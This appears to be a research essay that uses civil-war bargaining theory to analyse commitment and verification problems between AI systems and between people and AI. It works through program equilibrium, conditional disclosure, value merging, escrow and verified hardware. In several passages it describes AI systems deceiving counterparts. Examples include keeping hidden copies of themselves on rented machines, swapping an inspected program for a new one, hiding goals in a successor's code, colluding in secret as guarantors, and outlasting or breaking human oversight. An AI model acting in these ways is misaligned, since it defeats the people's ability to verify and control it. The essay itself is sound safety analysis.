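A side that gives up its leverage can lose most of its share without being attacked. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* uses the mathematician John Nash's bargaining solution, in which the parties choose the split that maximises the product of their gains over what each would get if talks failed, which need not be what each had before the two sides met. In the paper's example, a government and rebels would each get 35 from war, so the solution gives each side 50. Once the rebels have disarmed, the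 government can get 80 by attacking and the rebels would get 0, so the solution gives the government 90 and the rebels 10.

Goldstein sees no obvious compromise over self-improvement, because permitting even a limited amount would shift power somewhat. Powell's condition suggests this is too pessimistic. With a bargaining surplus of 30, a settlement can survive any shift smaller than 30. Suppose an off-switch that reached only some of an AI system's copies raised what people could secure by force from 35 to 60. A split that gave people between 60 and 65 would still hold.

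Verifying this kind of disarmament may be harder than counting rifles. An AI system that surrenders a data centre could keep a copy of itself on rented machines elsewhere, much as the Salvadoran rebels hid weapons.

### Reading each other's code

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe et al., 2020) distinguishes soft commitment devices, which change the incentives for keeping a promise, from hard ones, which remove the option of breaking it. A guarantor's threat is a soft device, while a program with no instruction to attack would be a hard one, provided that the other side can read it and nobody can change it.

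The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium in 2004. Each player submits a program to act on its behalf, and each program can read the other's code before it acts. The two programs form an equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

Suppose two AI systems replace the government and the rebels, and each must decide at the same moment whether to comply or attack. If both comply, each gets 50. If both attack, each gets 35. If only one attacks, it gets 80 and the other gets 0. Without access to each other's code, both attack, because each gets more by attacking whatever the other does.

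If both systems submit the same program, which complies if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise attacks, both comply and get 50. A system that submits anything else faces an attack and gets at most 35, so neither has a reason to switch.

This solution is fragile because it requires identical code. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, cite the objection that such programs cooperate only with exact copies of themselves. Two programs that differed only in the name of a variable would therefore fail to cooperate, which would be enough to start a war.

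They build on a version by Caspar Oesterheld (2019) that responds to the other program's behaviour instead of its text. With a small probability ε, the program complies unconditionally. Otherwise it simulates what the other program would do against it, and does the same. If the simulated program runs a simulation of its own, the chain continues until one of them complies unconditionally, which takes 1/ε steps on average. Two such programs always comply with each other. An opponent that always attacks succeeds only when the program complies unconditionally, so it gets 80 with probability ε and 35 otherwise. Complying is at least as good for the opponent if

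50 ≥ 80ε + 35(1 − ε), which means ε ≤ 1/3.

Another design, FairBot, complies if it finds a proof that the other program will comply with it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes significant practical hurdles to program equilibrium in its original form, and instead uses language models to interpret the other side's program approximately. This could make the idea usable with ordinary code, but the language model can misread the program.

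All these designs assume that the program the other side inspected is the one that acts. In Clifton's example, two robots must each press a button. Reading a robot's code does not prove that the code controls which button it presses, a problem he calls a credibility gap.

Disarmament widens the gap because it takes time. In the program game, both sides act once, immediately after exchanging code. In a settlement, system B might read system A's program in January and finish giving up its servers in June. If A loads a new program in July, it can attack and get 80, and B can no longer respond. The commitment problem remains because B learned only what A would have done in January.

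Like the rebels, B can accept at most a 30 percent chance that A ends up attacking with a program B never inspected, or about 4 percent if an attack would be catastrophic for B. To stay within the stricter limit for a year, B needs the risk that A replaces the inspected program in this way to be below roughly 0.4 percent a month. An inspection at the signing can't ensure that, so B would need to monitor A continuously or rely on hardware that A cannot alter.

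### Experiments with language models

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models can read strategic programs and write their own. They first gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game with the same structure as the choice between complying and attacking. The models had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated.

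The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the researchers removed comments and replaced the names of the strategies. When they scrambled every name in the code, it was still right 84 percent of the time. Models did worse on strategies that involved chance. Mistral Small, a weaker model, improved from 40 to 80 percent on the original code when it reasoned step by step.

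A side that could accept a 30 percent risk might accept an error rate of 12 percent, but one that could accept only a 4 percent risk would not. The comparison is rough, because some errors are false alarms and a wrong reading does not always lead to an attack. Later models may read code better, but errors could also be more common in a real settlement, because the strategies came from a public library and a party planning to cheat would write its code to mislead the reader.

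In a second experiment, agents based on the Kimi K2 model wrote programs that played against each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in a game of collecting coins on a grid. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents only to maximise their own score, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped. Each match had ten programming rounds, and each pair of programs played ten rounds of the game. Between programming rounds, the agents could see their opponent's last program and rewrite their own. The researchers repeated each match ten times in both games.

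The deceptive agents did not score much better than their opponents. The cooperative agents lost only a moderate amount to the other two types. The agents' programs read the opponent's code most in the first programming round and much less afterwards. But the agents still adapted to each other, since a language model acting as judge classified only 9.9 percent of later programs as unrelated to the opponent's previous one.

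Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the scores to simulate a population in which the more successful types spread. In the coin game, score-maximising agents took over completely. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. Transparent code therefore did not guarantee cooperation, and the outcome depended on the game and on which types were common at the start.

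This is useful evidence that language models can respond to each other's programs, but it does not test a settlement that requires disarmament. An agent that lost one round could retaliate in the next, which a disarmed party cannot do. The programs also bound the agents for only ten rounds at a time, after which the agents could replace them.

Other results also give reason for caution. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite a 2020 study by Hutter in which AI agents that learned by trial and error failed to settle on cooperation even though they were transparent to each other. Hammond and colleagues report a 2024 test of 15 language models that had to share fish stocks, pastures or the capacity to absorb pollution. Even the most advanced models prevented collapse in only 54 percent of cases.

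### Revealing secrets only to a side that is bound

Private information can prevent a settlement even when both sides could keep one. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe two countries on the verge of war over a territory. Country 2 could prove that its army is strong by admitting inspectors, but they would also learn which of two places is its weak point. Suppose country 1 would gain 10 from a sneak attack on the weak point and lose 20 from one on the other place. Without an inspection, country 1 would have to guess and would lose 5 on average, so it does not try. After one, it would know where to attack and would gain 10. Country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out, and if country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely, it offers too little for country 2 to accept, and they fight.

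In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, each side submits a device that reveals that side's secrets and carries out the agreed terms only if the other side's device will do the same. Otherwise, it withholds the information and punishes the other side. Country 1 can see the inspection report only if it has already bound itself not to exploit the report. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support any efficient agreement that gives each side at least what it could secure while the others punished it. The agreement needs no trusted third party to enforce it.

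They also show how programs could do this without having to match exactly. As in Oesterheld's version, the programs sometimes cooperate unconditionally, which leaves a small opening for cheats. If u is the highest payoff in the game, a cheat can gain at most

u × (1/(1 − ε)² − 1).

With a highest payoff of 80, this is about 1.6 if ε is 1 percent and 8.6 if it is 5 percent.

Disclosing a program may reveal secrets that its owner wants to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest AI systems could place copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies would read each other's full code and report only what the devices had agreed to reveal. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents. DiGiovanni and Clifton say the box would not be a mediator, because the systems and their copies would make all the decisions.

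Somebody has to build the AI system, and both sides have to trust it, as they have to trust the outsiders who receive and verify military information under some of the treaties that Mattes and Savun studied. Human inspectors cannot forget what they have seen, so a system that erases the information after checking it could do this work better.

The proposal helps more with reaching an agreement than with protecting a side that has disarmed. In the model, the devices act as soon as both sides have submitted them, and the threat of punishment deters cheating. A party without an army or servers can't carry out that threat months later. DiGiovanni and Clifton also present their result as an ideal and say that neither human institutions nor AI systems have the necessary transparency and power to commit. Systems trained separately by different companies may not understand each other's commitments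 unless the developers coordinate.

### Merging goals

*TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, suggests that technical methods for sharing control of powerful AI systems could help prevent wars over how to use them. Value merging goes further by having several systems replace their separate goals with one agreed compromise, or jointly build a successor that pursues it. In 2019 Wei Dai, who writes about AI strategy, suggested that this might let AI systems coordinate far more easily than people can.

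The parties first have to agree on how much weight each goal receives. Suppose the successor maximises

w × (value to A) + (1 − w) × (value to B).

If each side values every unit of the prize equally, the successor gives everything to the side with the larger weight. With equal weights, it has no reason to prefer one split to another. The parties can avoid both problems by making each additional unit worth less than the one before. If they use the logarithm of each side's share, a weight of 0.5 produces an equal split and a weight of 0.65 a 65–35 split.

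The weights will probably reflect each side's strength when they negotiate. Under Nash's solution, the weaker side in the worked example gets 50 if it merges while it can still fight, but 10 if it disarms first. It should therefore insist on agreeing on the successor's goal before it gives up any bargaining power.

Merging two AI systems resembles combining two armies into one. Johnson's models favour armies in which rebel leaders share command over those that rebel troops simply join. A merged AI system would be closer to shared command, because the compromise would govern all its decisions. Unlike a combined army, whose soldiers keep their old loyalties, a successor system built from scratch need not contain two factions.

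Two AI systems merging into a single successor are at risk until the merger is complete. The system that writes the successor's code could hide a preference for its own goal. Each side then has to hand over its resources and shut itself down, which disarms whichever goes first, and either could keep a copy of itself in reserve. Small, matched transfers would reduce the danger if neither side gained a sudden advantage along the way, but the parties would still have to inspect the successor and search for hidden copies.

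People cannot merge with an AI system in this way. They could build a successor that gave weight to human interests, but would then depend entirely on having specified those interests correctly and on the system continuing to pursue them.

### Escrow, verified hardware and human institutions

A soft commitment can work without anyone reading code. In an escrow arrangement, each side deposits something valuable with a third party and forfeits it by breaking the agreement. If the stronger side deposits something worth D and would lose it with probability g after attacking, an equal split in the worked example holds when gD is at least 30. Escrow also avoids a problem donors face with early payments, because the holder can keep the deposit until the dangerous period is over.

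For a deposit to deter an AI system from attacking, the system would have to still want the deposit after a successful attack. Computing power might qualify, but a system that won control of everything could seize it from the holder. The deposit therefore needs a holder that neither side can overpower, which is also one of the main requirements for a guarantor.

Verified hardware would deal more directly with the risk that one side replaces its program. A chip could report which program it was running, or run only programs that both sides had approved. The hardware would have to keep working after the weaker side had disarmed. It would also have to cover every machine that mattered, because a side could otherwise run a different program on ordinary chips in a secret data centre.

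*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines a similar problem between states. If the United States had AI systems capable of overpowering other countries and could not credibly commit to restraint, those countries might start a preventive war. The paper lists verifying claims about AI systems as one of the open technical problems. It also considers whether deliberately preserving an international balance of AI capabilities might better reduce the risk. Such a balance would resemble the internal protections in civil war settlements, because each state would keep the means to defend itself.

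Human institutions could offer rewards as well as punishments. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems property and contract rights, so that they gain from trade with people, and allowing them to take part in democratic politics. This resembles power-sharing and has the same weakness, because rights and property also make the other side stronger. He proposes limits on the growth of AI capabilities to keep the balance of power from shifting too fast, but someone would have to enforce those limits too. Hammond and colleagues note that the law on AI agents' contracts and responsibility for harm is still underdeveloped.

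### Promises that bind too well

Mechanisms that make promises believable can also make threats believable, so Hammond and colleagues call commitment a "dual-use" ability. For example, a criminal who locks a victim's files can demand more money if he can prove that he will restore them after payment.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group where Clifton has worked, describes AI systems that bind subagents to instructions others can audit. It warns that two systems could use such methods to commit to incompatible demands. If each binds itself to fight unless it gets 60 of the 100, they fight, and each can expect 35. Each also has a reason to commit first, because an opponent that is still free to choose will prefer 40 to a war worth 35.

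Clifton compares this race to a game of chicken in which each driver wants to be the first to throw out the steering wheel. He suggests that each side commit to fight only if the other refuses a specified split, which both choose by the same rule for dividing gains. He acknowledges that this method fails if they use different rules or estimate the payoffs differently.

He also discusses surrogate goals, which might protect the target of a threat. The target credibly adopts an additional goal that it does not really care about and that is slightly easier to threaten. An extortionist then threatens that goal, and carrying out the threat does no real damage. Surrogate goals do not help a party whose enemy wants its resources and has no interest in extracting concessions.

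Automatic punishment can overcome a guarantor's reluctance to act, but it also removes the chance to correct mistakes. Suppose a government loses 60 when it is punished. If a human guarantor punishes 40 percent of attacks and never punishes by mistake, attacking raises the government's expected loss from punishment by 24, which is too little to protect an equal split. If an automatic system punishes every attack but also 20 percent of governments that kept their word, attacking raises the expected loss by (1 − 0.2) × 60 = 48, which is more than enough.

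Hammond and colleagues illustrate the danger with Perimeter, the Soviet system also called "Dead Hand", which was meant to guarantee nuclear retaliation if the country's leaders were unable to order it. But keeping a person in charge does not always prevent mistakes. In 2003 an automated American missile defence system shot down a British aircraft and killed both people on board. Its operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it. Hammond and colleagues recommend keeping humans involved in high-stakes decisions, but acknowledge that some commitments are believable only if no human can intervene.

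### The functions of a guarantor

A guarantor can punish a breach, observe both sides, reward compliance and protect the weaker side. The table compares the AI mechanisms on these functions. Its entries are inferences from how the mechanisms work, not claims by their proponents.

| Mechanism | Punishing | Observing | Rewarding | Protecting the weaker side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading code | Only while the victim can retaliate | Planned behaviour at the time of inspection | Cooperation in return | Little after disarmament |
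| Conditional disclosure | Only while the victim can retaliate | Strength and other secrets | Access to information | Hides weak points from an unbound opponent |
| Value merging | Unnecessary if the merger is complete | Inspection of the successor | A share in the common goal | Depends on the agreed weights |
| Escrow | Loss of the deposit | Needs separate inspectors | Return of the deposit | Deters attacks but cannot stop them |
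| Verified hardware | Can block some breaches | Continuous, on the machines it covers | None | Strong if it covers every important machine |
| Human institutions | Courts, sanctions or shutdown | Audits and inspections | Rights, property and trade | Lasts while the institutions stay strong enough |

Conditional disclosure and code reading mostly serve the same purpose as observers, and could serve it very well, but they do not give a disarmed party a new way to defend itself. Verified hardware comes closer to a peacekeeping force between two armies, because it could obstruct an attack as well as report one. A combination would be stronger than any single mechanism. For example, the parties could read each other's programs before signing, lock them into verified hardware while they disarmed, and hold deposits in escrow in case the hardware failed.

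### Where the civil war evidence applies

The most informative lesson from civil wars is that the weaker side is safest if it keeps some leverage until its protection is working, as the Salvadoran rebels did, partly by deceit. If AI systems expected to break a hardware lock within a year, the lock would have the same weakness as a guarantee with a known end date. So would human oversight that people planned to end once the systems seemed trustworthy.

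A guarantor need not be militarily stronger than both sides. In Aceh the monitors were unarmed, but Indonesia wanted aid and a good reputation, and other states could withhold both. People could act as guarantors between two AI systems for as long as they had the power to punish either one, but a conflict between humanity and AI might have no outside party with similar leverage.

Other AI systems might serve as guarantors. Like any guarantor, they would need their own reason to protect people, and they might side with the systems they were supposed to restrain. Hammond and colleagues warn that many proposals for making AI safe depend on AI systems not secretly cooperating. A guarantor built from the same model as one of the parties would be an especially doubtful choice.

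AI systems might also verify each other's intentions directly. A readable program could prove much more than the gestures available to civil war parties, at no risk to its owner. However, present AI systems consist largely of learned numerical settings instead of readable rules, which Goldstein gives as one reason people would struggle to predict what these systems will do in a conflict. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner avoided this problem by having their models write ordinary programs. An agreement could require AI systems to act only through such programs, but the parties would then have to ensure that the underlying model could not act in any other way.

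The figures from civil wars cannot be used to estimate how often agreements among AI systems would fail, or how much a hardware lock would help. The estimated reduction in risk from UN missions comes from settlements that involved human soldiers, foreign aid and leaders who could retire into politics, and it is uncertain how much of that reduction the missions caused.

The timing of failures may also differ. Civil war settlements are often most at risk early on, but if AI capabilities keep growing, the balance of power will keep shifting after both sides have carried out the agreement. The parties would then need protection that adapts to later shifts, or a limit on how fast either side's power can grow.
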